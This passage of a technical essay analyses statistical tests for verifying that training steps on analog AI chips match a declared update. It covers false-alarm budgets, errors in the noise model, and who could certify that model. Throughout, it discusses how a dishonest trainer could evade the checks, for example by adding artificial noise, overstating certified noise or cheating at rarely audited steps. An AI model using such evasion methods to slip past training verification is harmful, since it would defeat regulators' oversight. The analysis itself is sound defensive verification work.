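The projection does well in the first four cases because it measures whether the declared update is present at its full size. If the trainer skipped the step, none of the update is present. If the trainer used other data, only the part that both gradients share is present, so the verifier doesn't need to know what the other data were.

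In the fifth case, which may be the most important one for a regulator, the trainer runs the whole declared step and adds some undeclared training. The projection has no power here because the declared update is present at its full size and the addition is at right angles to it. Only a statistic that covers other directions can detect the addition, and the sum of squares can do so only if the addition is almost as long as the declared update. A verifier who suspects particular data can instead project the residuals onto the gradient for those data, which brings the requirement back down to about 3.3.

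The 97% power of the sum of squares against a skipped step is also fragile, because a forger could make the artificial noise half a percent smaller. This would offset the missing shift and bring the sum back to its average under honest training. The projection would still detect this forgery.

A different learning rate may be easier to detect than the table suggests. If most of the noise comes from the pulses, a higher rate usually means more pulses and therefore more noise, and a noise variance 1% too high raises the sum of squares by 3.6 standard deviations.

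The tests become much less sensitive if the noise is 100 times the predicted change, the other end of the range reported for memory devices, instead of ten times. The predicted update then has a total length of only about 5. The sum of squares would hardly ever detect a skipped step, though the projection would still detect more than 99% of them. The learning rate would have to be about 70% too high for the projection to detect the error reliably, compared with about 7% at the lower noise level.

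Amram and colleagues point out that no test can have power against every alternative, and they suggest using several tests with different strengths. A verifier who runs three tests can split the 5% false alarm rate among them. The sum of squares then needs a total shift of 52 instead of 49, and a projection in a known direction needs 3.8 instead of 3.3. These increases are small, and the three tests together cover most of the cases in the table.

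No choice of statistic changes the fact that the test judges how the noise is distributed, not whether it arose physically.

### The false alarm budget

At a false alarm rate of 5%, a verifier who audits 10,000 honest steps would get about 500 false alarms. Donoho and Jin retell the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague explained that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

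If a false alarm could lead to a lost contract or an investigation, the verifier might accept only one false alarm in every hundred audits of this size, or one in a million steps. The smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value from *N* simulations is 1/(*N* + 1), so the verifier needs 999,999 simulations per step, or about 10 billion for the whole audit.

The stricter false-positive rate reduces power surprisingly little. For 95% power, the sum of squares needs a total shift of about 68 instead of 49, and the projection needs 6.4 instead of 3.3. The main drawback is the extra computation.

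The verifier can stop early for almost every honest step. At a rate of one in a million, the claimed update fails only if it scores higher than all 999,999 simulated ones, so it passes as soon as one simulated update scores at least as high. Half of all honest steps would pass after the first simulation, and the average would be about 14 simulations. An honest audit of 10,000 steps would take roughly 144,000 simulations, but the verifier would still need all 999,999 for each step that the test rejects.

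The other shortcut is to run perhaps 1,000 simulations, fit a curve to the scores and use it to estimate how rare the claimed score is. But the one-in-a-million threshold of a normal distribution is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, and 1,000 simulations would almost certainly produce no scores that high, so the estimate depends on the shape of the chosen curve. If the scores followed Student's *t* distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, which looks similar to a normal distribution near the middle, the false alarm rate at that threshold would be about 170 in a million. The verifier would get nearly two false alarms per audit instead of one in a hundred audits.

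A verifier can also judge the rejections as a group, as Tukey proposed. With 10,000 honest steps and a 5% rejection rate, about 500 steps should fail, with a standard deviation of about 22, so 600 failures would be 4.6 standard deviations too many. If the test catches 95% of false steps, about 80 false steps among the 10,000 would be enough for the verifier to notice, but not to identify them. This group test needs only 19 simulations per step, but it assumes that honest steps fail independently.

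### What the checking costs

Rasch and colleagues say that a full AIHWKit simulation of an analog chip on a digital one often takes two to five times as long as ordinary digital training. For a small image classifier on an NVIDIA V100 GPU, one pass through the data took 60 seconds in simulation and 15 seconds in ordinary training.

The main reason to train on analog chips is to save energy. Le Gallo and colleagues cite a projection that analog accelerators could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as an NVIDIA A100 GPU, though this is not a measurement of analog training. If it applies to training, and if a simulation's energy use is proportional to its running time, simulating a step once would take roughly 80 to 700 times as much energy as performing it on the chip.

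With early stopping and an average of 14 simulations per audited step, auditing about 1.4 to 3.5% of the steps would use as much energy as an entire digital training run. Beyond that point, training on digital chips would have used less energy overall and been much easier to verify.

The test takes less computation when the noise model is simple. If a formula gives the mean and standard deviation of each weight's update, the verifier can calculate the step once digitally and compare the sum of squares or the projection with its known distribution. Auditing 1% of the steps this way would use about 0.4 to 1.4 times as much energy as the whole analog run. Unlike with the ranking method, the false alarm rate depends on the formula being accurate in the extreme tail.

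A log of the activations and errors would reduce the verifier's computation further. The verifier could then simulate the pulses without repeating the forward and backward passes, although the log would also need checking.

### Adding up evidence over many steps

If a trainer's departure from the declaration shifts the residuals in the same way at every step, the verifier can detect smaller shifts by combining steps, provided it adds each weight's residuals before squaring the totals. Over 100 steps, the shifts add up to 100 times their size in one step, while the independent noise grows by a factor of only 10. The smallest detectable shift per step therefore falls by a factor of 10, from 49 to 4.9. Blanchard and colleagues express the same gain by dividing the detectable distance by the square root of the sample size.

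Squaring first discards the signs, so steady shifts no longer stand out from random ones. The smallest detectable shift then falls only with the fourth root of the number of steps, to about 15 per step after 100 steps. But squaring first is better when the shifts point in unrelated directions, because adding them first makes them partly cancel and leaves the smallest detectable shift at 49 per step.

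A trainer who secretly pursues another objective throughout the run would probably cause shifts in a consistent direction. Using a different random batch at each step would cause shifts that vary more. The verifier could use both calculations and split the false alarm rate between them.

Projections don't have this problem. The verifier calculates each step's projection onto its own predicted direction and adds the results. If the trainer always uses a learning rate that is too high, every projection tends to be too large, even though the gradients point in different directions. After 100 steps with a predicted length of 51 each, the verifier could detect a learning rate that is only 0.7% too high.

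The difference between two distant checkpoints is already the sum of the updates between them, but the verifier cannot calculate a separate projection for each step. If the gradients changed direction during those steps, some of the evidence will have cancelled.

Combining steps also makes the limit on false alarms easier to meet. A single verdict on the whole run at a 1% false alarm rate needs only 99 simulations of each step, because the verifier can combine the first simulation of every step into one simulated audit, the second into another, and so on. But a few false steps may go undetected among thousands of honest ones.

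### Auditing only some steps

Given the computation required, a verifier would probably audit a random sample of steps, chosen after the trainer has committed to the record. Such an audit will usually miss falsification that is limited to a few steps. If the verifier audits 1% of the steps with a test that has 95% power, the chance of catching the trainer is less than 1% for one false step, about 9% for 10, and 95% for about 314.

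Auditing only some of the steps also weakens the combined tests. The smallest steady departure that the verifier can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of audited steps, so auditing 100 steps out of 10,000 makes it ten times as large as in a full audit.

On the other hand, fewer tests mean fewer false alarms. With 100 audited steps, a rate of one in 10,000 per step keeps false alarms to about one in a hundred audits, and 9,999 simulations per step are enough to reach that rate without early stopping. The total shift that the projection requires falls from 6.4 to about 5.4.

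The test is more powerful at steps where the predicted update is large compared with the noise, so it makes sense for the verifier to audit those steps with higher probability. But every step needs some chance of selection, because the trainer can also work out which steps are hard to check and would have an incentive to cheat there.

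## What errors in the noise model do to the test

The power calculations above assumed a perfect noise model, and a simple argument suggests that the test fails without one. Every certified model is somewhat wrong, and a test that pools 262,144 weights can detect small errors, so honest chips will fail it. The verifier can widen the threshold to let them pass, but the test will then also miss real departures.

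The first premise is hard to dispute, because the fitted models differ so much from real devices. Particle physicists have the same problem, although their simulators are very good. In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) explain that physicists look for new particles by comparing collision data with simulated predictions of the accepted theory. The simulators rely on approximations and on parameters estimated from earlier experiments, so a rejection shows only that the data and the model disagree. According to Amram and colleagues, the simulators are not precise enough for many collisions that involve the strong nuclear force, and a test could detect a discrepancy when there is no new physics.

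The rest of the argument depends on the statistic and on the size and type of the error. The calculations below continue the 512 by 512 tile example, with independent, normally distributed noise unless stated otherwise.

### How small an error makes honest chips fail

Suppose that the real variance of the noise is 1 + *e* times the variance in the model. Each squared residual then averages 1 + *e* instead of 1, so the sum over *n* weights rises by *en*. Its standard deviation is about √(2*n*), so the sum moves by

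*en* / √(2*n*) = *e*√(*n*/2)

standard deviations, which is 362*e* for the tile. If the real variance is 1% above the model, the sum moves by 3.6 standard deviations, and about 97% of honest steps fail a test that should fail 5%. A 1% error in the variance is only a 0.5% error in the standard deviation. Choosing a stricter false alarm rate doesn't solve the problem, because a test designed for one false alarm in a million would still reject about 13% of honest steps.

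The verifier needs to know the variance to within about 0.3% to keep the movement below one standard deviation. Even at that limit, 26% of honest steps would fail the 5% test. Keeping the failures to 10% requires an error of no more than 0.1%. Larger networks and pooled steps require still more accuracy. When the verifier adds up the sums of squares from 100 steps, an error of 0.03% moves the total by one standard deviation.

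These limits apply to the average error over the tile. If the modeled noise is too high for some devices and too low for others, the errors mostly cancel. Independent errors of 10% in each device's variance would typically move the sum by 0.07 standard deviations. Errors are harmful when all the devices share them, as with a wrong allowance for read noise.

The verifier could measure the average variance precisely enough. A variance estimate from *m* normally distributed measurements has a relative error of about √(2/*m*), so the 2.6 million residuals from ten honest steps on the tile would give the variance to within about 0.09%. The chip's noise level would then have to stay the same until the audit, despite wear and changes in temperature and the weights.

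Overestimating the noise variance reduces the test's power. If the real variance is 1% below the model's, honest steps almost never exceed the upper threshold, but the smallest total shift that the test can reliably detect rises from 49 to about 71. If the verifier also rejects sums that are too small, it will reject most honest steps.

Ranking the claimed update against simulated ones doesn't protect the verifier from errors in the noise model, because the simulator uses that same model. Running more simulations only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong cut-off.

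The table shows how often honest steps would fail a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. As before, each weight should move by a tenth of its noise standard deviation.

| Error in the noise model | Sum of squares | Largest residual | Projection on predicted update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real variance 0.1% higher | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Real variance 1% higher | 97% | 6% | 5% |
| Real variance 10% higher | over 99% | 17% | 6% |
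| One device 50 standard deviations from its prediction | 96% | over 99% | 5% |
| Mean updates 3% larger, noise unchanged | 5% | 5% | 34% |

So the second premise is true of the sum of squares but not of every statistic. A small variance error barely affects the projection, because the projection is a single number whose standard deviation changes by only about half the percentage that the variance does. Variance errors also have fairly little effect on the largest residual, but it depends on the tails of the noise. If honest residuals followed Student's *t* distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to the right variance, about 40 weights per tile would exceed the threshold of 5.2 standard deviations.

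A single faulty device can also distort the sum of squares, because squaring exaggerates large residuals. Kania and colleagues show that a sum of absolute values can tolerate larger errors in the predicted means, under their measure of total error. In the tile, one device that is off by 50 of its own standard deviations moves the sum of squares by 3.5 of that sum's standard deviations, but moves the sum of absolute residuals by only 0.16. The sum of absolute residuals has almost as much power against evenly spread shifts, since the detectable total shift rises only from 49 to about 50. But a 1% variance error still moves it by 3.4 standard deviations.

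### What a wider threshold lets through

To accept honest chips whose variance may be up to a fraction *e* above the model's, the verifier has to raise the threshold for the sum of squares by *en*. A shift of *δ* standard deviations in every weight raises the sum by *nδ*². If the chip's real variance matches the model's, the shift therefore fits within the allowance whenever *δ* is at most √*e*, which is 0.1 standard deviations for an allowance of 1% and 0.32 for 10%.

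In the example, the whole update is 0.1 standard deviations per weight. A 1% allowance reduces the power of the sum of squares from 97% to 5% against a trainer who skipped the step and submitted artificial noise. The projection would still catch that trainer, but it has no power against undeclared training at right angles to the declared update. An allowance of 0.25% is enough to hide an undeclared gradient half as long as the declared one from the sum of squares.

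A better statistic would not necessarily recover the sensitivity lost by widening the threshold. If the shifts from the undeclared training are also normally distributed across the weights, and the verifier doesn't know the data that produced them, then noise plus shifts has exactly the same distribution as slightly stronger noise. No test on the residuals from that one step can distinguish the two.

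*Adaptive estimation of the sparsity in the Gaussian vector model* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2017) analyses this problem for noise whose variance is unknown but lies in a known range. Not knowing the variance hardly matters if the departure affects fewer than about √*n* weights (512 for the tile), but it matters more as the departure spreads to more weights. *Detection boundary in sparse regression* (2010) reports a similar contrast for regression.

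Auditing more steps doesn't lower the √*e* limit if the verifier squares the residuals at each step. The allowance and the effect of the shift both grow in proportion to the number of steps, so a shift that fits within the allowance for one step also fits within it for any number of steps.

Radio engineers have studied the same limit in detectors that measure a channel's total energy, also a sum of squares, to decide whether the channel is in use. *SNR Walls for Signal Detection* (Tandra and Sahai, 2008) calls it an SNR wall, a signal-to-noise ratio below which a detector can't work reliably however many samples it takes. In simulations for *Eigenvalue based Spectrum Sensing Algorithms for Cognitive Radio* (2008), uncertainty about the noise level pushed the energy detector's false alarm rate far above its 10% limit. With a signal 100 times weaker than the noise, going from 40,000 to 180,000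 samples barely changed how often it detected the signal. That signal strength corresponds to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, as in the tile example.

### A threshold for each execution

In *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (September 2026), Alimoğlu found a similar limit in a very different system, a test for AI workflows whose outputs vary from run to run. A language model answered a question, and the operator committed to the answer. A challenger then ran the same question *k* times and used a standard numerical representation of text to measure how far the committed answer was in meaning from each new one. The challenger accepted the answer if the median distance was at most 0.608.

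This threshold came from 15 questions with three answers each. On 15 other questions, the check accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But when an operator gave a confident, false answer to the right question, the check caught only 3 of 29 falsehoods with one rerun and 2 of 29 with five. The extra reruns improved the estimate of the distance, but the distance was usually below the threshold. Honest answers were typically only 0.088 apart, so a threshold loose enough for the most variable questions was far too loose for most others.

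Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each question, equal to the average distance between the reruns plus one standard deviation. With five reruns, this rule caught 19 of the 29 falsehoods and accepted all 15 honest answers. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 caught only 9. The new rule also caught 11 of 15 falsehoods from an attacker who knew it and designed answers to pass, while the original threshold caught none of them. With three reruns, however, it rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers, because three distances give a poor estimate of the spread.

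The samples are small, and zero rejections in 15 honest trials is compatible with a true false alarm rate of almost 20%. The study also tested the new rule on stored results rather than in a working system. Its percentages do not carry over to analog chips.

The reason for the failure does carry over, since a threshold wide enough for the noisiest honest case misses departures in quieter ones, however many samples are taken. Dividing each weight's error by its own predicted standard deviation already gives an analog test a separate threshold for each device and step. But Alimoğlu's reruns measured the real system's actual spread, while repeated runs of AIHWKit would measure the simulator's spread, including any error in the noise model.

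### Errors in the predicted change

The noise model can also be wrong about how far each weight should move on average. Suppose it gives every device the tile's average gain, while the real gains vary by 30%. With a mean update of 0.1 standard deviations, the prediction for each weight is typically off by 0.03 standard deviations. For a single step, this raises the false alarm rate of the sum-of-squares test only from 5% to about 9%.

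Errors in the mean and errors in the variance have opposite effects over many steps. The table shows how many standard deviations each would move an honest chip's result if every update went in the same direction.

| What the verifier calculates | Variance 1% too high | Gains unknown by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares for one step | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps, squaring each step's residuals first | 36 | 3.3 |
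| 100 steps, adding each weight's residuals first | 3.6 | 33 |

Adding the residuals across steps first reduces the harm from variance errors. With a 1% variance allowance, the test then misses steady shifts of only up to about 0.01 standard deviations per weight per step after 100 steps, compared with 0.1 without the addition. But a gain error accumulates exactly as a steady shift does. If the verifier widens the threshold to allow for the gain error, the test misses steady shifts of up to about 0.03 standard deviations per weight per step, however many steps the audit covers.

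An error in the average gain of the whole tile affects the projection instead. If every device moves 1% further than predicted, the projection shifts by 0.5 standard deviations in one step and by 5 over 100 steps. A learning rate 1% too high would have the same effect. The verifier can therefore check the learning rate only as accurately as it knows the average gain, even though with a perfect model it could detect an error of 0.7% over 100 steps.

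### Fitting the unknowns during the check

Particle physicists deal with imperfect simulators by treating each uncertain quantity as a *nuisance parameter*, which affects the data but is not what they are testing. They compare the best fit that the accepted theory can achieve with any reasonable values of these parameters to the best fit that also allows for new physics. If the second fit is much better, the disagreement between the data and the accepted theory probably isn't due to the nuisance parameters. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) explains that the profile likelihood ratio, the statistic that compares the two fits, has a distribution that does not depend on the true values of the nuisance parameters. This restores a known false alarm rate, though generally only for large samples.

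Amram and colleagues describe how to do this when the simulator has no usable formula. Physicists train a classifier to distinguish data simulated with different parameter values from data simulated with the standard values, which shows how each parameter changes the results. They must then check that honest simulated data produce about the same distribution of test results at several parameter values. A verifier could do the same with AIHWKit by varying the mean step, the pulse-to-pulse variation and the read noise. This protects only against errors that the chosen parameters can describe.

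In the tile, fitting one gain for all the devices would weaken the test only slightly. A single step determines the gain to within about 2% of its nominal value, and the fit uses up only one of the 262,144 directions in which a departure could lie. The verifier has to limit the fitted gain to values that a working chip could have. A skipped step gives a gain near zero, which any reasonable limit would exclude, but a learning rate almost 10% too high could pass if the limit were ±10%.

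Fitting the noise level stops variance errors from causing false alarms, but the fit also absorbs any evenly spread shift, so the sum of squares loses nearly all its power against such shifts.

Genetics researchers accept a similar loss when they test thousands of genes at once. Bradley Efron proposed replacing the theoretical distribution of results for genes with no effect with an *empirical null* fitted to the data. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* describes one of his methods, which fits the null to the centre and width of the central peak in a histogram of the test results. The correction can be large. In a gene example from *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025), the fitted standard deviation was 1.33 instead of the theoretical 1, a 77% increase in variance.

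According to *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007), the empirical null reduces accuracy but is sometimes unavoidable. It works best when most genes show no effect, so that the peak consists mainly of noise. It would therefore suit a verifier looking for a departure that changes a few hundred weights, but undeclared training that slightly changes every weight would widen the peak itself.

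### Calibrating each device

The verifier could also try to fit a separate gain for every device during the audit, but ordinary training steps provide very little information about each gain. When each update is a tenth of the noise, estimating a gain to within 30% takes about 1,100 steps, and that estimate is no better than knowing how much the gains vary in general. Estimating a gain to within 5% would take about 40,000 steps.

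A separate calibration is much faster. The 200-pulse procedure described earlier could measure each gain to within about 5% under ideal conditions, which would reduce the prediction error for each weight from 0.03 standard deviations to 0.005. When the verifier adds residuals over 100 steps, the gain errors would then move an honest result by 0.9 standard deviations instead of 33.

That would still make about 23% of honest audits fail a 5% test, so the verifier would need a small allowance, a better calibration or fewer steps. The calibration also takes the tile out of use and doesn't determine the noise level.

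### Statistics that do not need the noise level

A verifier who suspects a steady departure can look for it without knowing the variance. *Optimal multiple change-point detection for high-dimensional data* (2020) notes that sums of squares need the exact variance and suggests replacing them with a U-statistic, which combines different observations instead of squaring each one.

For two training steps, the verifier would multiply each weight's residual in one step by its residual in the other, then add up the products. Independent noise makes positive and negative products equally likely, whatever its variance, so the total averages zero when the training is honest. A shift that is the same in both steps makes the total positive. The verifier could use the residuals to estimate how much the total varies, and a small error in that estimate barely affects the false alarm rate.

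With two steps, multiplying their residuals can detect a total shift of about 41 per step, while squaring the sum of the residuals could detect a shift of 35 if the variance were known. With all pairs among 100 steps, both methods can detect almost the same shift, about 4.9 per step. The steps shouldn't be consecutive, because the reading at the end of one would also be the reading at the start of the next, and its error would enter both residuals with opposite signs.

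This method fails if the undeclared training pushes the weights in unrelated directions at each step. It also can't distinguish a steady departure from an uncorrected gain error, because both give residuals that agree from step to step. The verifier still needs accurate predictions of the mean, though it no longer needs a precise variance.

Statistics that ignore the overall noise level are also vulnerable to correlated noise. Some radio detectors look for correlations between measurements instead of total energy, and for a while they seemed to have no SNR wall. *SNR-Walls in Eigenvalue-based Spectrum Sensing* (Bollig, Disch and colleagues, 2016) proves that one such detector has a wall when engineers are unsure how strongly the noise itself is correlated.

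Very weak correlations can matter in a tile too. Suppose supply voltage fluctuations make all the weight changes in a training step larger or smaller together, typically by about 3%. The resulting correlation between two weights is only about 0.00001 in size, but together these correlations across the tile raise the projection's false alarm rate from 5% to about 30%.

### Comparison with a second chip

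The verifier could run the declared step on another chip of the same design and compare the two updates. Errors that affect the predictions for both chips equally, such as a wrong formula for how the average step size depends on the weight, then cancel. But the difference between the updates contains the noise of both chips, so the detectable total shift rises from 49 to about 69, even if the verifier knows the noise level.

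If the verifier repeated the step ten times on the second chip and averaged the results, the detectable shift would fall back to about 51. The spread among the repeats would also let the verifier estimate that chip's noise variance to within about 0.09%, though the first chip's variance may differ by more than that. The verifier would have to reprogram the starting weights before each repeat.

In theory, a test can also need more samples when a second set of samples replaces a known reference distribution. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) analyzes tests on samples from *n* categories. The number of samples needed to detect a fixed difference grows as √*n* when the reference distribution is known exactly, and as *n*<sup>2/3</sup> when both distributions are unknown. If the test must also accept distributions up to half as far apart as those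 it has to reject, the number grows almost in proportion to *n* in both cases. A tile's residuals are not samples from categories, so these formulas don't give the number of chip runs, but they suggest that tolerating small differences still takes more runs when the reference is a second chip.

The fixed differences between devices also remain. If the gains on each chip vary by 30%, the difference between corresponding gains on two chips varies by about 42%. In that respect, an uncalibrated second chip predicts the update less accurately than a model that uses the average gain.

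Repeating the step on the trainer's own chip would cancel these differences as well, and would measure the actual noise, as the reruns in Alimoğlu's study did. The verifier would need control of the chip soon after the original step, before its devices changed much, and a way to restore the starting weights accurately.

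## Who could certify the noise model

Almost every version of the test relies on someone's measurements of how the analog devices behave, and the trainer and the verifier must accept the same measurements to agree on a verdict. A *certificate* would settle in advance which measurements they accept. It is a statement by an accountable body that a named noise model describes named chips within a stated error, under stated conditions and until a stated date. An accountable body is one that has something to lose, such as its accreditation, if the statement is false.

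### What a certificate would contain

A certificate that named only an AIHWKit preset would leave out most of what the verifier needs. The figures in this table use the earlier example of a 512 by 512 tile.

| Entry | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Average noise variance and its uncertainty | An error of more than about 0.3% makes the sum of squares unreliable |
| Average gain and its uncertainty | An error of 0.2% moves the projection by one standard deviation over 100 steps |
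| Gain of each device | Unknown gains look like a steady departure from the declared training |
| Correlations between devices | A fluctuating supply voltage moves many weights together |
| Temperature and voltage range | Both can change the size of a step |
| Limit on pulses since calibration | Devices may respond differently as they wear |
| Reading procedure, with times | Read noise and drift affect the claimed update |
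| Simulator version and settings | One AIHWKit option can change the noise near a weight's bound by a factor of ten |
| Rules for recalibration | The chip will eventually drift outside the stated error |

The limits on operating conditions could be tight. If the noise variance rose by 1% per degree, the chip would have to stay within about a third of a degree of its calibration temperature to keep the error below 0.3%. The certificate could allow a wider range if it included a formula for the effect of temperature, but then the verifier would need a trustworthy thermometer on the chip.

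Wear could make a certificate expire during a single training run. If the average step shrank steadily by 10% over 10 million pulses, it would be 0.2% smaller after 200,000. The handwritten-digit training run described earlier might give each device 600,000 pulses, so the certificate would expire a third of the way through. A limit on pulses would therefore be more useful than a calendar date, although drift and ageing would still require a date.

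### Certifying a design or a chip

Measuring more devices on one chip doesn't show how much that chip differs from others. This is a problem for the least expensive approach, which is to certify a chip design once and apply the result to every copy. Suppose the average noise variance differs between chips with a standard deviation of 1%. Even if the certifier knew the design's average exactly, only about 24% of chips would lie within 0.3% of it.

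The remaining chips would need individual measurements. The residuals from ten updates of a full tile would be enough to estimate a chip's average noise variance accurately, although reading the weights would take much longer than applying the pulses.

A certificate could therefore have two parts. The first would cover the design: how the step size depends on the weight, which devices have correlated noise, and how temperature matters. The second would give the parameter values for one chip. A laboratory could establish the first part once, but somebody would have to measure the second for every chip, and again as the chip aged.

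### The incentive to overstate the noise

A trainer who plans to cheat wants the certified noise to exceed the real noise. If the certificate overstates the variance by 4%, the sum-of-squares test in the example can miss an evenly spread undeclared update twice the size of the declared one.

The trainer can raise the noise estimate without inventing measurements. Calibrating on a warm day, taking too few readings of each weight or including an unusual number of bad devices would all raise it. These choices may even look cautious, because engineers often consider it prudent to overstate errors.

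The verifier could also reject updates with too little noise. If the certificate overstated the variance by 4%, the sum of squares for honest steps would be about 14 standard deviations too low. But a trainer who controls the digital readings can add artificial noise to the honest steps and leave it out of the dishonest ones.

An overstated noise model also protects honest trainers from false alarms, so it isn't evidence of bad intentions. Conversely, a verifier who wanted to discredit a rival company or country could certify too little noise, making honest training steps fail verification.

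An outsider may have trouble checking either claim. Analog training hardware is so scarce that there may be no spare chips to buy. Even with a spare chip, an outsider could measure only what its circuits expose, and the ordinary readout circuits are much too coarse to detect a single update.

### Who might do the work

No candidate has good access to the chips, the right expertise and no stake in the result.

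| Candidate | Access to devices | Competence | Trade secrets | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | All chips, including production tests | Knows the materials and circuits best | May refuse to publish device data | Wants customers to pass |
| Operator of the chips | Its own chips, under working conditions | Knows the workload, perhaps not the device physics | Wants to protect its weights and data | Gains most from overstated noise |
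| Independent laboratory | Whatever the applicant supplies | Could acquire the equipment and skills | Can sign a confidentiality agreement | Often depends on the applicant's fees |
| National metrology institute | Has to buy or borrow chips | Strong on measurement uncertainty | Foreign firms may not trust it | Few commercial pressures, but belongs to one government |
| International inspectorate | Depends on a treaty | Would have to build up expertise | States may fear espionage | Needs credibility with all its members |

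For a commercial client, the chipmaker might be a good enough certifier. It has a reputation to protect and usually doesn't know which customer will want to cheat. It also wants to advertise low noise, which partly offsets any interest it has in certifying a generous noise level. None of this helps if the chipmaker and the operator are the same company, or if both answer to the same government.

The chipmaker could write the model, a laboratory could test chips it chose itself, and a public body could review the evidence. Certification of random number generators already works roughly like this.

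### Cryptographic noise sources

Cryptography needs numbers that an attacker can't guess, and many devices generate them from physical noise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) both have standards for judging such noise. *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2026) compares the two agencies' standards.

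In the German scheme, AIS 20/31, the applicant, usually the developer, gives an accredited laboratory prototypes, a description of the generator and evidence that the generator meets the requirements. The laboratory evaluates the generator and writes a report. A certification authority such as BSI then checks the report, asks for more evidence if necessary, and issues the certificate.

The applicant also has to justify a *stochastic model*, which describes the noise source mathematically using random variables. Schindler (2023), in *Overview of AIS 20/31*, calls this model the core of evaluating a physical generator. Even if the output looks random, the applicant must show that the model fits the source, using physics, engineering, published research and test data.

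NIST's standard, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Sönmez Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), covers similar material, but a stochastic model is optional. It measures the noise by its *min-entropy*. If an attacker's best guess is right with probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A fair coin has one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has about 0.74.

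The applicant must state how much entropy the source provides and justify the figure with a technical argument. It must also supply at least a million raw samples. The applicant then restarts the source 1,000 times and collects 1,000 samples each time to check that the source doesn't repeat itself after a restart.

The laboratory estimates the entropy from these data and uses the lowest of the applicant's claim and its own estimates. If the estimate from the restart data is less than half the initial estimate, the source fails. Otherwise, the restart data can lower the final figure. A developer therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the entropy if the tests detect it.

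But the tests can miss it, because they make statistical assumptions that some sources violate. NIST added a note to the final version of the standard saying that the estimation methods should support an in-depth analysis of the noise source, not replace it. In *Lessons Learned Validating 90B Entropy Sources*, Hall and Celi (2023) also remind applicants that their estimate must come from their own analysis of the source.

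Applicants' justifications vary widely in quality. NIST's John Kelsey ranks typical ones from weakest to strongest, starting with "There's gotta be a bit in there somewhere" and ending with experiments that test the applicant's model. Passing some statistical tests is the second weakest on his list. Someone certifying analog noise models would probably see a similar range, and the fact that a network trained successfully would be one of the weaker arguments.

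### Who collects the data, and what happens afterwards

NIST allows three ways of collecting the samples. The laboratory can do it, the applicant can do it with someone from the laboratory watching, or the applicant can do it alone and sign a statement that it followed the documented procedure. The documentation must let someone else repeat the collection later, identify the hardware and software version, and give the operating range, including temperature and voltage.

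Under NIST's scheme, a device keeps testing its noise after certification. It runs start-up tests on at least 1,024 consecutive samples, then tests continuously during operation. One approved test checks for a value that repeats too many times in a row. If each sample has one bit of entropy and the false alarm probability is 2<sup>−20</sup>, or about one in a million, the test raises an alarm after 21 identical values.

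Sönmez Turan and colleagues acknowledge that continuous tests have few resources and will probably detect only gross failures. The German scheme requires a fast test for total failure and an *online test* for smaller faults, which the developer must tailor to the stochastic model. An analog chip could run similar tests to find dead columns or failed converters, but they would not be sensitive enough to show that its noise variance was still within 0.3% of the certified value.

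The strictest rules can also exclude working hardware. *NIST Special Publication 800-90B Comments* warns that the standard's sanity check after restarts fails some correctly working entropy sources much more often than intended. It also objects to the requirement that the assessed entropy stay the same under all expected conditions, which would exclude almost all commercial sources. A certificate for analog training would similarly need the noise to stay constant within a narrow margin.

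### Why a cryptographic certificate would not be enough

A certificate for a random number generator has to guarantee a minimum amount of randomness. If the developer understates the entropy, users collect more samples than they need. For analog training, the certifier needs an accurate value because errors in either direction do harm. Taking the lowest estimate, as NIST does, would make cheating harder to hide but cause more honest trainers to fail.

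Schindler's example of a stochastic model shows the difference. The model assumes that coin tosses are independent and that the coin has some fixed but unknown probability of heads. It therefore fits any ordinary coin, even if the probability slowly drifts. The evaluator estimates the probability and calculates the entropy from it. One class of physical generator can qualify with a min-entropy of 0.98 bits per output bit, which allows the more likely side a probability of up to about 50.7%.

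A noise model for training can't have parameters this free, because if the noise level is fitted, undeclared training that is spread evenly would be counted as noise. A model broad enough to fit more chips also lets more kinds of cheating pass as noise.

The applicant's role also differs. NIST's testing approach assumes that the developer understands the source of randomness and has made a good-faith effort to build a suitable one. The attacker is normally someone else, who wants to guess the random numbers. In a check on training, the applicant may be the party the certificate is meant to constrain, so its signed statement that it collected the data properly would be weak evidence.

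The German scheme's division of certification between companies would still be useful. Schindler describes how one company can certify the inner physical generator and another can later certify the complete device that contains it. Similarly, a chipmaker could certify the behaviour of its tiles, and the company that built the computer could add the effects of its power supply, cooling and reading circuits.

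### Nuclear material accountancy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to check organisations that may want to deceive it, which makes its work closer to the regulatory use of a training test. It verifies that countries have not diverted nuclear material from declared uses, and one of its methods is a kind of bookkeeping. For a given period, the operator of a plant calculates

*material unaccounted for* = starting stock + receipts − shipments − final stock.

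If nobody has removed any material and every measurement is perfect, the result is zero. Scales, chemical analyses and estimates of material stuck in pipes all have errors, so the result is rarely zero. The IAEA compares the result with its expected standard deviation, much as a verifier would judge a residual.

The operator supplies the measurements, and inspectors check them by choosing items at random, weighing them and sending samples to laboratories for analysis. Comparing the inspectors' values with the operator's helps reveal false entries that would make the books balance.

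The operator can't simply claim that its instruments are poor. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires a plant's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or be of equivalent quality. The agency also publishes target values for the uncertainty of common measurement methods, with separate figures for random and systematic errors. Specialists from laboratories, plants and inspectorates help set these values, which reflect what good laboratories can achieve in routine work.

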